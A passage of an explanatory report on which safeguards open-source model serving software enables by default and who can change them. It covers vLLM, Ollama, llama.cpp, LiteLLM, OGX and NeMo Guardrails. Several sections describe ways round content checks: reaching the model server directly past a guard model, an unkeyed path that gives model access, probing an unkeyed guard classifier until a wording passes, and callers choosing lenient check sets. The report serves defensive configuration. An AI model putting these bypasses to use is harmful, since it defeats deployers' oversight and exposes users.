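# Who Controls the Safety Settings in Open-Source Model Serving Software

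## What is model serving software, and where can a safeguard sit in it?

Model serving software is the set of programs that turn a trained AI model into something people can use. A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and it needs a program to load it into memory, feed it text and pass on its output. Some developers keep this file on their own machines, while others publish it. A model that anyone can download and run is called an open-weight model, whatever its licence. The program that loads the model and answers requests over a network is an inference server. Common open-source examples are vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp's server and Ollama. The deployer, the person or organisation that runs the software, usually adds other components, such as a chat window, a gateway that handles keys and routing, or an agent framework that lets the model use tools. Everything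 between the parameters and the user is called the serving stack.

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of scale. In April 2025, the researchers used FOFA, a search engine that indexes internet-connected machines, to count 320,102 publicly reachable services running one of 15 programs from the stack. Ollama accounted for 155,423 of them, and Open WebUI, a chat window that people often pair with Ollama, for another 37,242. The total includes about 24,500 Jupyter notebooks, a general programming tool, and excludes every server behind a firewall.

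### The path of one request

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model on its own machine, and an employee asks the internal assistant to look up a customer's late order and draft an apology.

The employee's question first reaches an application such as Open WebUI, or a program built with an agent framework such as LangChain. The application puts the question in a list of messages, each with a role. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the usual roles as "user", "assistant" and "system", the last for directives on how the model should act. A safety prompt is a standing system message that tells the model what to decline. The application also attaches the tools the model may call, in this case an order lookup, so tool permissions belong at this step. So do any rules that a person must approve an action or that code must run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine.

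The application then sends the package over the network, very often in the format OpenAI devised for its own service. An inference server can accept the same format. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, OpenAI's client library can call a vLLM server on the deployer's machine.

Many deployers put a gateway in between. LiteLLM is a typical one, and ordinary web proxies such as nginx do part of the same job. The gateway checks the caller's key, picks a server and writes a log; LiteLLM's *VLLM* covers this arrangement for a self-hosted vLLM server. A gateway can also call a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* gives the deployer four moments for such a check:

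- before the model sees the prompt;
- in parallel with the model, with the answer held back until the check finishes;
- after the model has answered, on both prompt and answer;
- on the logged text only, in which case the check blocks nothing.

None of this happens until the deployer adds a check to the gateway's configuration. By default, the check then runs only on requests that specify it. The deployer can also set it to run on every request or, in the paid edition, on requests made with particular keys.

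The inference server comes next, and it has two access controls. One is the network address on which it accepts connections, which may admit only programs on the same machine or anyone who can reach it. The other is an API key, a secret string that the caller must present. vLLM's key is optional and covers only some of the server's functions, so the maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, advise deployers in vLLM's *Security* to put a proxy in front of the server to handle authentication, rate limits and logging.

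vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes a server that divides its work among several processes. One receives the request and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments on which a model operates. A second schedules the request alongside other people's. A worker process for each graphics chip runs the model, and the server decodes the resulting tokens into text and streams it back. None of these steps checks the content of the text. vLLM accepts add-ons both where requests arrive and where the model picks its next token, so a deployer can insert a content check at either point, but must supply the check themselves.

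The safety prompt reaches the model through a chat template, which normally ships with the model. A language model continues a single sequence of tokens, so the template combines the list of messages into one string, with markers to show who is speaking. Even closely related models can need different markers, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B do despite sharing a base model, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers drastically reduce performance. NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow* shows that in Dynamo, a system for serving models across many machines, the front end applies the template just before routing the request. After this step, the safety prompt is part of the same token sequence as the user's question, and the model gives it more weight only if it was trained to. Deployers can also supply their own template, and some have to. The *OpenAI Compatible Server* documentation for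 nm-vllm, an older offshoot of vLLM, explains that chat requests fail when a model comes without one.

Then the model computes a score for every possible next token, the server picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Trained refusals act at this stage. The developer trained the model to decline certain requests, and that tendency is stored in the parameters, so every downloaded copy includes it. Anyone who has the parameters can change it through further training. A watermark would act when the server picks a token. It tilts the choice among plausible tokens so that the finished text carries a statistical pattern that readers can't see but a matching detector can find.

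The answer passes through the gateway again on its way back to the user, and a guard model can read it there. This is harder with streaming, where the user sees the answer word by word, because a check on the whole answer must either hold the text back or finish after the user has read the beginning.

In the example, the model's first output is probably a call to the order-lookup tool rather than an apology. The agent framework runs the lookup, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole conversation down the stack again. A long task may repeat this dozens of times, each time adding text that came from a database, a web page or an email rather than from the user. LiteLLM has a setting that excludes tool results from scanning, so a deployer can run a guard model on every request and still leave this text unchecked.

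### Content safeguards and access safeguards

There are two kinds of safeguards along this path. Content safeguards act on what people ask or what the model produces, while access safeguards limit who can reach a server or what a program may do. Logs let someone find out later what happened, but they don't stop anything, so strictly they are neither kind.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Family | What a stranger can learn from outside |
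|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model's parameters | Content | Something, by sending prompts |
| Safety prompt | Application, then chat template | Content | Usually nothing; some servers return it on request |
| Guard model | Gateway or application | Content | Little, unless a block message gives it away |
| Watermark | The choice of each token | Content | Nothing without the matching detector |
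| API key | Gateway or inference server | Access | Whether the server demands one |
| Network address | Inference server | Access | Whether the server answers at all |
| Tool permission | Agent framework or inference server | Access | Whether the server advertises tool use, but not the limits on it |
| Log | Any layer | Neither | Nothing |

The last column matters a good deal for the evidence. A researcher can test an access safeguard by sending a harmless request without a key and reading the status code that comes back. Hou and colleagues worked this way: a code of 200 meant that the server had done what they asked, while 401 or 403 meant that some form of access control had turned them away. In SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys did something similar at length. Over 293 days they recorded 175,108 Ollama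 hosts in 130 countries, each an exposed server in the sense that strangers could reach it over the internet. They could read off which models the hosts held, and that over 48% advertised tool calling. (That label tells an outsider what the host supports. It does not show that anyone has connected a tool.)

The same project's only figure on content safeguards is a count of hosts running standard "uncensored" system prompts, which are written to remove the model's safety guardrails. It found at least 201, about 0.1% of the hosts. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because the scan caught only prompts that the server returned. The count doesn't show whether the other 99.9% had kept their safeguards or ever had any.

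More scanning would not solve this, because a scan reaches the inference server directly, while guard models and safety prompts mostly sit in front of it, in the gateway and the application. A server that appears from the internet to have no safeguards may sit behind an application that filters everything the company's own staff type, or behind nothing. Researchers could send forbidden questions, but they could not tell from a refusal which layer produced it, and they would be testing other people's hardware without permission. Even the chat template is hidden on vLLM servers unless the deployer has chosen to publish it. The large published figures about serving software therefore measure access and do not show how content is filtered, since a server that requires a key may check nothing that passes through it, and an open server may run a model that refuses many requests.

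### Default, opt-in, opt-out and hard-coded

A default is the value a setting has unless someone changes it. vLLM's request log, which records the requests a server receives, has had two different defaults.

In version 0.10.0 of vLLM, the server logged requests by default. Deployers could pass a flag to turn the log off, and there was no limit on how much of a prompt it could print unless they set one. *Adjust docs to add disable-log-requests* (Hamda, 2025) proposed adding that flag to GitLab's instructions for running vLLM, so that anyone who copied them would get no log. Version 0.10.1 turned the log off by default, added a flag to turn it on, and made the old flag obsolete. The software could still keep a log, but deployers who had never changed the setting lost theirs when they upgraded. In version 0.17.0, deployers who turn the log on get only request numbers and parameters at the ordinary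 level of detail, and must choose the debugging level to record the prompts themselves.

A hard-coded behaviour has no setting. If vLLM's maintainers had deleted both flags and left the log running, the log would have been hard-coded on. By contrast, access control was hard-coded off in OpenVINO Model Server, an inference server from Intel. The 2025 edition of OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* states that the server's endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) have no access restrictions or encryption of their own, and tells deployers to supply both with a firewall or a proxy. Hard-coded behaviour in open-source software is harder to change than a setting, but a deployer who can program can edit the source and build a different version.

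Engineers call software secure by default when it ships with its protective settings on. For some settings, the protective choice depends on who is being protected. A request log helps a deployer trace misuse, but it also stores people's private questions on disk. A program can also be secure by default in one respect and not in another. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine until someone changes that setting, according to its documentation. But it lacks authentication, as Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring, points out in *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*. Once Ollama is open to outside connections, anyone who can reach its address can use it without a key.

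A mistake about a default setting can reverse the meaning of a measurement. Hou and colleagues write that Ollama is open to the public by default, which contradicts Ollama's documentation and SentinelLABS's account. If they were right, 155,423 reachable Ollama servers would show what happens when deployers leave a setting unchanged. Under the documented default, either the deployer or whoever prepared the installation took a step that made each server reachable.

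### Hosted services and self-hosted models

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude on the developer's own service, the company that trained the model also runs the inference server, the gateway and the application. It can screen every request with a guard model, keep logs, limit how fast an account may send prompts, close the account, and change any of this for all users within hours. Customers cannot remove a check that runs on the company's machines unless the company offers a setting for it.

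With a self-hosted open-weight model, those roles belong to different parties. A developer trains and publishes the model. Separate groups of maintainers write the inference server, the gateway and the agent framework. A platform operator may rent out the machine, and the deployer puts the pieces together. Of the safeguards described above, only the trained refusals and whatever the chat template contains are sure to come with the model. The developer may publish a guard model or recommend a safety prompt, but the deployer has to install it. The software's interfaces reflect this. Hou and colleagues studied 15 programs whose official documentation described 158 endpoints, of which 28 were for loading, listing, inspecting or deleting models and 5 were for checking content. The count is a loose indication, since an endpoint is only one way to build in a check.

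A few companies' training decisions affect most of the exposed Ollama servers. SentinelLABS found the same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, at the top of its ranking by every measure it tried. But decisions about keys, guard models and logs are made separately by whoever runs each of the 175,000 hosts, many of them on home connections.

Mixed arrangements are common. A platform operator that hosts another company's open-weight model can filter requests much as the developer of a closed model would. Ollama's program can run models on the user's own machine or in Ollama's cloud. The company does not see prompts to local models, but prompts to cloud models go to its servers, where it says it processes them without storing them. Because so many servers accept OpenAI's format, a deployer can move an existing application from a hosted service to their own server by changing an address,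 a key and a model name. The application keeps working, but without the provider's guard models, rate limits and abuse team.

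## What do the main inference servers switch on and off at start-up?

Every self-hosted model needs an inference server, so the server's defaults reach even those deployers who never install a gateway or a guard model. vLLM's defaults probably matter most in professional use. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, calls it the most widely used open-source inference engine, with over 5.6 million installations a month through Python's package tool and over 2.5 million monthly downloads of its container image. (Luu works on vLLM, and automated builds make up an unknown part of both figures.)

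The table compares vLLM with four alternatives. SGLang competes with vLLM in data centres. llama.cpp's server and Ollama are popular on laptops and single machines. Hugging Face Transformers is a library that other programs call to run a model, so some rows don't apply to it. Each cell describes what the software does when someone starts it with the default settings.

| | vLLM | SGLang | llama.cpp's server | Ollama | Transformers |
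|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Later than release 0.26.0 | Current, undated | August 2026 | Current, undated | Release 4.46, October 2024 |
| Network address | All of the machine's connections | Same machine only | Same machine only | Same machine only, except in the container image | None: a library |
| Authentication | None until the deployer sets a key | None until the deployer sets a key | None until the deployer sets a key | None available | Not applicable |
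| Content check | None | None | None | None | None |
| Program code shipped with a model | Refused | Refused | Not supported | Not supported | Refused |
| Tools the server itself can run | None | None | None | None | None |
| Log of prompts | Off | Off | Off | Off | None |
| Watermark | None | None | None | None | Two methods, both off |

vLLM changes quickly: Luu counts 1,918 changes merged in June 2026 alone. PyPI, the index from which most people install Python software, carries release 0.29.0, and IBM's *ppc64le/linux/: vllm versions*, a list of builds for IBM's own processors, already includes 0.30.0. The llama.cpp column rests on firmer ground, because Debian's *llama-server* is a manual page that lists every option the program accepts.

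### Who can connect

SGLang's *Server Arguments* gives the default host as 127.0.0.1, an address that accepts connections only from the same machine. llama.cpp's server and Ollama use the same default. For vLLM, *vllm server usage server arguments* from Red Hat, which sells a supported build, gives the default host as "None", which vLLM's start-up code has treated as every network connection the machine has. On a laptop at home, other devices on the same network can then connect, though the router normally blocks connections from the internet. On a rented cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can connect.

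The SGLang page that documents the local-only default address also has, near the top, a sample configuration file that makes the server listen on every network interface, turns on request logging and sets no key. Anyone who copies the file to try the software overrides the local-only default and runs a server that outsiders can use without a key if the network lets them through.

A server that listens only on a local address can still receive requests from outside websites, because a web page runs inside the visitor's browser and can send requests to a server on the visitor's own machine. The browser checks the server's reply to see which websites may read it, a mechanism called CORS. By default, llama.cpp's server permits every website, and Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* shows the same default for vLLM. A malicious page could therefore use the model and read its answers unless the browser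 blocks the request. Ollama permits only pages from the local machine unless the deployer adds others. Once a deployer turns on tools in llama.cpp, the server stops accepting requests from outside websites by default, so its maintainers evidently had this risk in mind when they added tools.

### Ollama's two addresses

Ollama's official container image explains how Hou and colleagues could come to call the program public by default when its documentation says the opposite.

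A container is a packaged copy of a program that runs with its own private network. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so a program that listened only there would be unreachable even from the host, the computer running the container. Ollama's example command for running its official image sets no listening address and only has Docker, the program that runs the container, forward Ollama's usual port from the host. This can work only if the image already sets Ollama to listen on all of the container's network connections, overriding the program's own default. Docker accepts the forwarded traffic on all of the host's network connections unless the command names a particular one.

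Someone who installs Ollama as an ordinary Mac application therefore gets a private server, while someone who follows the container instructions on a cloud machine with a public address and no firewall gets a public one without changing Ollama's address setting. The claim by Hou and colleagues is wrong about the program itself but close to right for a container run as documented, although the deployer still has to forward the port.

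Scans that count exposed servers don't show whether the deployer changed Ollama's setting or merely ran the container. Ollama also publishes instructions for tunnelling services such as ngrok, which carry outside traffic to a server that still listens only locally.

### Three policies in one security guide

vLLM's maintainers publish a long security guide, and it is unusually frank about what the software leaves open. Its settings follow three different policies.

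Features that could hand control to a stranger are off until the deployer asks for them. In vLLM's current guide, this group includes:

- tool servers, which let a model call outside programs;
- development endpoints, one of which lets a caller run arbitrary internal commands on the engine;
- endpoint plugins, which are third-party code that adds new functions to the server's web interface;
- loading adapters while the server runs, an adapter being a small add-on that changes how the model behaves.

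The maintainers took some care over these settings. vLLM loads an endpoint plugin only if the deployer names it, although it loads every other kind of installed plugin automatically. Loading adapters requires two separate settings, so a deployer can't enable it with a single mistake. The list of settings has also grown since release 0.26.0. The server now rejects requests that include their own instructions for processing images, video or audio, because a hostile caller could use them to exhaust its memory.

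A feature that is off by default can still be unsafe once someone turns it on. vLLM's demonstration tools include a code interpreter that runs model-written Python in a container. The container has no network isolation by default, so code that an attacker gets the model to write may be able to reach other machines on the deployer's internal network. llama.cpp's built-in tools can read and write files and run shell commands. According to Debian's manual page, they run directly on the host machine unless the deployer specifies a container, and the page warns against enabling them in untrusted environments.

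Resource limits, by contrast, are on until the deployer lifts them. By default, vLLM won't download an image or recording larger than 256 megabytes, decode an image of more than about 179 million pixels, or accept an audio clip longer than ten minutes. It also limits embeddings, which are inputs that a caller has already converted to numbers. A compressed embedding of a few hundred bytes can unpack into hundreds of gigabytes, so the server checks the unpacked size first and allows at most two gigabytes. The guide for vLLM 0.26.0 listed three such media limits, and the current guide lists six.

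Some of these limits are loose. One parameter sets how many answers the model writes to a prompt, and the server allows up to 16,384 by default. The maintainers suggest 64 or 128 for servers open to the public. The default limit will stop a request that would crash the machine, but a caller can stay under it and still use a great deal of computing time. All the limits in this group protect the server from its callers and don't restrict the content of the model's answers.

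The remaining protections are off until someone turns them on, and authentication is the best known. Traffic between the machines of a large installation is also unprotected by default. It travels unencrypted, and PyTorch, the library that carries much of it, accepts connections from anywhere without checks. PyTorch's developers left out authorization for performance reasons. Even on a single machine, PyTorch may open its own port on every network interface, so a deployer who restricts vLLM's main address may still have a second port open. The guide recommends using a firewall.

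Two less obvious protections follow the same policy. The first is a list of sites from which the server may fetch images linked in a request. Unless the deployer supplies this list, a caller can point the server at an internal address that the caller could never reach directly. The second protects the privacy of customers who share a server. To save work, vLLM keeps the intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. Reuse makes the first word of the answer arrive sooner, so an attacker can time the responses to test guesses about what someone else has typed. vLLM's guide cites research in which the timings separated right guesses from wrong ones almost perfectly (0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) with openings of only eight tokens. An application can prevent this by attaching a secret value to each customer's requests,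 so that only requests with the same value share results. The application has to add this value itself, and it loses some of the speed that sharing provided.

Much of the difference between the limits and these other protections is whether one value suits everybody. Most deployers can tolerate a ten-minute limit on audio, but the person who runs the server has to supply a list of trusted websites or a boundary between customers. This argument is weaker for authentication, since a program can generate a random key the first time it starts, as Jupyter does for its notebooks.

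### What the API key leaves open

The gaps in vLLM's key exist because the server requires the key only when a request's path (the part of the web address after the server's name) begins with one of four prefixes. These prefixes cover the functions that most applications use, such as chat, text completion and listing models. The server accepts requests to any other path without a key.

Some of the open paths are harmless health checks, but others let a caller use or control the model. One exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service and leads to the same inference functions as the protected paths, so a stranger who knows about it can use the model without the key, even on a server that has one set. The guide singles out this path as "particularly concerning". Scoring, ranking and classification each have an open path too, although the server also offers scoring and ranking at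 protected paths. On servers that generate text, which include nearly all chat servers, other open paths let a caller pause the model, cancel other people's requests or start an update of the model's parameters. Someone with access to the update path might be able to change how the model behaves, including any refusals its developer trained into it.

The key's coverage has widened. It applied to one prefix in the guide for vLLM 0.20.0, three in the 0.26.0 guide, and four in the current guide. The 0.26.0 guide listed one text-generation path both as protected by the key and as a way to get around it, an error the current guide has corrected.

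Adding prefixes one at a time still leaves a new function open unless its path matches the list. An endpoint plugin, for example, can add a function at almost any path, and outside the four prefixes that function needs no key unless the plugin's author wrote a check. If everything except a short list of health checks required a key, a function that a developer forgot to protect would still be closed. The maintainers recommend that deployers build a version of this rule themselves, with a proxy in front of vLLM that forwards only requests to paths the deployers have chosen.

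How likely a deployer is to learn all this depends on which manual they read. vLLM's own guide explains it explicitly and warns against relying on the key alone. The table in Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* lists five paths, of which three are inference functions that need the key and two are health checks that don't. It omits the other open paths. Red Hat's build could differ from the public one, but the table is more likely incomplete, in which case a reader who relied on it would think the server better protected than it is.

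vLLM also has an optional second interface, for programs that communicate through a protocol called gRPC, and no key protects it at all. It is off by default. In release 0.26.0 it could only generate text, whereas the current version can also pause the engine, start configured updates to the parameters and shut the engine down. A deployer who turned the interface on some releases ago and has upgraded since may be exposing more than they originally agreed to.

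SGLang has one key for ordinary use and another for administration. Its option list shows no default value for either.

### Content checks and guard models

None of the five programs has a built-in content check. The clearest evidence is Debian's manual page for llama.cpp's server, which lists every start-up option. There are well over a hundred, including eleven shortcuts that each download and start a particular model. No option filters prompts or answers, and none of the shortcuts is for a guard model. vLLM's security guide is many pages long but doesn't mention harmful content.

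The closest these programs come to a filter is control over the form of the output. llama.cpp's server can force an answer to follow a grammar, for instance to guarantee well-formed data, and it can make chosen tokens more or less likely. A deployer could use the second feature to suppress a particular word, but that doesn't detect whether an answer helps someone build a weapon, and the same answer can be written in other words.

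All of the servers can run a guard model, but they run it like any other model. To screen an internal assistant, for example, a deployer starts the assistant's model and then the guard model, usually as a second server with its own address. The application sends each prompt to the guard model first, and its code has to read the returned label and decide what to do. If the label is acceptable, the application sends the prompt to the assistant's model, and it may then send the answer to the guard model for a second verdict. The serving software handles these as three unrelated requests and does not connect the guard model's verdict with the assistant's answer. Anyone who can reach the assistant's server directly can bypass the guard.

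Ollama and llama.cpp's server can hold several models at once, which makes it easier to run a screening model alongside the assistant. llama.cpp's server allows four by default when it runs as a router, and Ollama allows three for each graphics chip. Both choose the model by the name in the request, so a request that names the assistant goes only to the assistant, and screening it takes a separate request. If a machine has room for only one model, Ollama queues the request for the second and unloads the first when it is idle, so screening a conversation could require swapping models in and out of memory at every turn.

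Some guard models are classifiers that return scores instead of text, and vLLM's classification path is among those its API key doesn't cover. If a deployer runs such a guard model on vLLM, an outsider without credentials could send it one draft after another until a wording passed.

### Watermarks in Transformers

Transformers is the only one of the five that comes with watermarking. Its better-known method is SynthID Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Hugging Face added in release 4.46. Before the model produces each token, the method combines the few preceding tokens with a set of secret keys to give every candidate token a series of scores, each 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the keys. The method then shifts the choice towards candidates with more 1s, in rounds like those of a knockout tournament, one for each key. Watermarked text therefore scores above the average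 of about one half for ordinary text, and a detector with the keys can measure the difference. Detection needs a reasonable length of text and works poorly where the model had little choice of words, as in a one-line factual answer.

The older method is simpler. For each position, it uses the preceding token to pick a pseudo-random quarter of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, and adds 2 to their scores before sampling. This multiplies the odds of a green token relative to any non-green token by about 7.4 (e²). Unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. If a detector finds 90, about 6.5 standard deviations above that average, the text is almost certainly watermarked. The method's key has a default value that anyone can read in the library's source code, so if a deployer doesn't change it, any other user of the library can detect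 or imitate the watermark.

Both watermarking methods are off unless the program calling Transformers supplies a watermark configuration with its generation request. Where the law requires marked output, someone has to add that configuration. The other four programs choose tokens with their own code, so a model loses its watermark when a deployer moves it from Transformers to one of them. This includes SGLang, which can use Transformers' implementation of a model when it lacks its own but still chooses the tokens itself. On vLLM, a deployer could restore the watermark by writing an add-on.

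### One plain start command

Suppose someone rents a cloud machine with a public address, installs vLLM, and types:

`vllm serve RedHatAI/Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-FP8`

This command starts a small Llama model that Meta trained to follow instructions and Red Hat then compressed. It specifies only the model, so every other setting takes its default.

| Safeguard | Running? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | They are part of the parameters |
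| Safety prompt | No | Unless the application sends one or the model's template contains one |
| Guard model | No | The deployer would have to start one and write the code that consults it |
| Watermark | No | vLLM has no such option |
| Local-only address | No | The server listens on all connections |
| API key | No | No caller needs credentials |
| Encryption | No | Prompts and answers travel as readable text |
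| Block on code shipped with the model | Yes | vLLM runs only its own code for this model |
| Block on tools, plugins and development functions | Yes | Each needs a separate request |
| Resource limits | Yes | The media limits have nothing to do here, since the model reads only text |
| Limit on requests per caller | No | The maintainers leave this to a proxy |
| Separation between customers' cached prompts | No | All callers share one cache |
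| Log of prompts | No | vLLM's web layer normally prints a line with the caller's address and the result |

Only the training that Meta gave the model affects what this server will write. Many cloud companies' firewalls block incoming connections until the customer opens a port. If this one does, strangers can't reach the server. The platform operator provides that protection, and it ends when the deployer opens the port so that colleagues can use the model.

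If the deployer adds a key, the row on credentials changes from "no" to "partly". Colleagues' applications must then send the key, but a stranger who knows the SageMaker path can still use the model without it. If the deployer started the same model with llama.cpp's server or an ordinary installation of Ollama instead, only programs on the rented machine could connect, but every row about content would be the same.

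## Who can set a safeguard, and whose setting wins?

A server's default applies only if nobody else has set the value, and quite a few people in a serving stack can set it. The deployer can usually override the others, because the software runs on the deployer's machine. But if the deployer never looks at a setting, it keeps the value somebody chose earlier in the chain, and callers decide any setting the deployer leaves to them.

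OGX, one of the systems in the table, is an open-source server that runs an agent's loop of model calls and tool calls, and forwards the model calls to an inference server such as vLLM. Its team renamed it from Llama Stack partly because people thought the old name meant it worked only with Meta's Llama models. Red Hat's *Llama Stack to OGX migration* confirms that OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for running models, uses the new name from version 3.5EA1. The platform of Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, screens every request to its Responses interface before it reaches the model.

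| Party | A setting it controls | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Model publisher | Sampling values shipped with the model | The deployer, and for most values the caller |
| Packager | Safety components bundled in OGX's starter image | The deployer, whose own configuration replaces the bundled one |
| Maintainer | vLLM's distrust of chat templates that arrive in a request | The deployer, but not the caller |
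| Platform operator | Aleph Alpha's screening of every request | Whoever writes the policy, which can block, label or allow each category |
| Deployer | The checks that a gateway runs on every request | Callers, if the deployer lets them |
| Application developer | The checks that an OGX request asks for | Nobody further down, unless the application offers users the choice |
| End user | The temperature, if the application offers it | The application developer, by fixing the value |

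One person can hold several of these roles. Someone who runs Ollama on a laptop is both the deployer and the end user, and can change nearly everything in the table that applies to Ollama.

The default set by vLLM's maintainers stops callers from replacing the publisher's chat template and thereby dropping any safety prompt it contains. Deployers can override this default by choosing to trust callers' templates.

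### The publisher's sampling values

Many publishers ship a small file with recommended values for how the server picks each token. vLLM used to ignore this file unless developers asked for the publisher's values, according to an example program in vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*. Since release 0.8.0, in March 2025, the server has applied the file by default whenever a model comes with one. The vLLM release notes list this as a breaking change.

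For an ordinary sampling value, vLLM takes the first of these that exists:

1. the value in the request;
2. the value with which the deployer has overridden the publisher's file;
3. the value in the publisher's file;
4. vLLM's built-in value.

vLLM works through the list separately for each value. If the publisher's file sets two values, the deployer overrides one and the request changes the other, the server uses the deployer's choice for the first and the caller's for the second. The deployer can also tell vLLM to ignore the file altogether. Modular, which makes a competing server, documents a similar order for its own software: the user's value first, then the model's, then the program's.

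The order looks simple, but it didn't protect one caller's setting from the publisher's. SorenNumind (2025), in *[Bug]: Temperature is ignored in vLLM 0.8.0/0.8.1*, reported that a model had stopped responding to its temperature setting after an upgrade. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. If *s*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the chance of picking that token is

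*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*),

where the sum covers every token the server is still considering. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. SorenNumind sent ten random characters to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, at a temperature of 10. Under the older release this produced random output up to the length limit. Under 0.8.0 it produced a sensible reply that the input seemed to be meaningless.

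The publisher's file had set two other values. One limited the server to the single most probable token. The other limited it to the smallest group of top tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.1%, which is nearly always one token too. With one candidate left, the fraction above equals 1 at any temperature, so the caller's temperature had no effect, even though the server had accepted it as the order of precedence required. vLLM's maintainers closed the report as a changed default rather than a bug, and SorenNumind confirmed that ignoring the publisher's file fixed the problem.

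The maintainers had trouble reproducing the fault at first because vLLM combines values differently when a Python program uses it as a library. If the program passes any sampling values of its own, vLLM discards all of the publisher's, even for settings the program didn't specify. The temperature of 10 therefore took effect, and the model wrote gibberish.

This difference between merging and replacing matters more when the file contains safeguards. fips-agents' *Configure Safety Shields*, a tutorial for running OGX on Red Hat's platform, warns that a deployer's configuration completely replaces the one in the starter image, so anything the deployer leaves out is lost, including the bundled safety components. A deployer who writes a new configuration to change an unrelated setting, such as where the server stores files, can therefore remove a safeguard without knowing it existed.

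The publisher's file can also set a limit that callers cannot override. If it specifies a maximum number of new tokens, vLLM applies that maximum to every answer, even when a caller asks for a longer one. The deployer can still lift the limit. The file also holds defaults that callers can override, and only the server's documentation distinguishes them from the limit.

A publisher can do little for safety through this file anyway, because the file supplies values only for functions the server already has. For example, it could not make vLLM watermark a model's text.

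### Three ways to attach a content check

OGX calls a content check a shield. The deployer registers the shield on the server under a name, and an application selects it by including that name in a request. According to fips-agents, OGX then runs the shield on the input and on the model's output, and refuses the turn if the shield finds a violation. A request without a shield name goes to the model unchecked.

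There is a reasonable case for letting each application's developer choose its shields. The tutorial registers two, one that checks program code for dangerous patterns and one that uses Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, to check for content such as hate or help with crimes. A coding assistant may need the first and a customer service bot the second, and the developer of each application knows which. The drawback is that every developer has to remember to request the shield.

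The configuration's "default shield" setting is easy to misread. It chooses the shield for a separate function that classifies text and never blocks anything, and the tutorial doesn't describe it as applying to requests that name no shield. Red Hat's *Using FMS Guardrails for AI safety* gives instructions for registering a shield against email addresses, US social security numbers and card numbers. The sample registration covers only system and user messages, so a deployer who copies it will probably leave the model's answers unchecked.

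A gateway can let the deployer, rather than the application, decide whether a check runs. By default, LiteLLM runs a check only on request, but the deployer can change this, and the newer way to do so is with a policy. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies* describes how a deployer groups checks into a policy, which takes effect only when attached to all requests or to particular models, or, with a paid licence, to particular teams and keys.

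If several attached policies match a request, LiteLLM runs the one with the broadest scope first unless the deployer sets another order. A company-wide check can then reject a request before a team's own check runs. Callers can add checks by naming further policies in the request, and those run last.

Whether callers can remove checks depends on the administrator. In an example from LiteLLM's 2025 *Quick Start*, a caller tries to switch off a check for a single request, and the gateway returns an error because an administrator has already barred the caller's team from changing checks. Without that bar, the caller could presumably have switched the check off.

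LiteLLM's rules for combining policies can lead to mistakes. A deployer can mark a company-wide policy as a fallback, which runs only when no other attached policy applies. A team with one mild check of its own then loses the stricter company-wide checks. The documentation is also inconsistent about removing a check. In its example, a company-wide policy masks personal data and blocks prompt injection (text written to hijack the model's instructions), while a testing team's policy drops the masking. LiteLLM says the team gets only the prompt-injection check, but elsewhere on the same page it describes matching policies as additive, in which case the company-wide policy would still mask the team's data. An administrator can resolve this with LiteLLM's test page, which lists the checks that a given team, key or model would get.

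Even a check on "all requests" may not cover everything that passes through the gateway. LiteLLM can forward some requests directly to an outside service, at addresses it calls pass-through endpoints. LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* explains that no checks run at such an address, not even those set for the whole organisation, until the deployer turns them on there.

On NVIDIA's platform, an administrator creates a "virtual model", a name that callers use in place of the real model's, and lists the checks to run separately for prompts and for answers. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Architecture* explains that every request to that name then passes through the checks, with no action by the caller. If a check blocks the prompt, the main model never runs. Answers go unchecked if the administrator lists checks only for prompts.

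NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations* describes three ready-made sets of checks:

- "content-safety" uses a guard model to sort prompts and answers into 23 categories of unsafe content, and blocks what it finds;
- "self-check" asks the main model whether the prompt breaks a general policy, and doesn't examine the answer;
- "default" applies no safety checks at all.

The last one is meant for development and for comparisons. An administrator in a hurry could still easily pick it for its name.

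Red Hat includes the open-source version of NVIDIA's checking software, NeMo Guardrails, in OpenShift AI, where it has been generally available since version 3.4, according to Red Hat (2026). Someone with administrative permissions deploys it as a server that receives requests, checks them and passes them to the model. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes two ways callers can avoid this check.

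The administrator can load several sets of checks and mark one as the default, but a caller can pick another by naming it in the request. Red Hat's example loads a strict set and a lenient one together, so anyone who can reach that server can choose the lenient one. An administrator who wants strict checks for everybody should load only the strict set.

The second way arises because the checking server may change or drop parts of a request. Red Hat therefore suggests that applications with advanced needs, such as tool calling, send the request to the model and the text to the checker as separate steps. The safeguard then works only if the developer makes the application call the checker and act on the result, so the decision is again the developer's, as it is in OGX.

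### One request through each system

Suppose a company forbids its staff to send customers' card numbers to its model and has a working check for them. An employee pastes a complaint containing a card number into the official assistant, and the check blocks it. A developer in another department, who has never heard of the check, then writes a script that summarises complaints every night. One of those complaints contains the same card number.

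| System | Does the check run on the script's request? | Who could leave it out | Where someone could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
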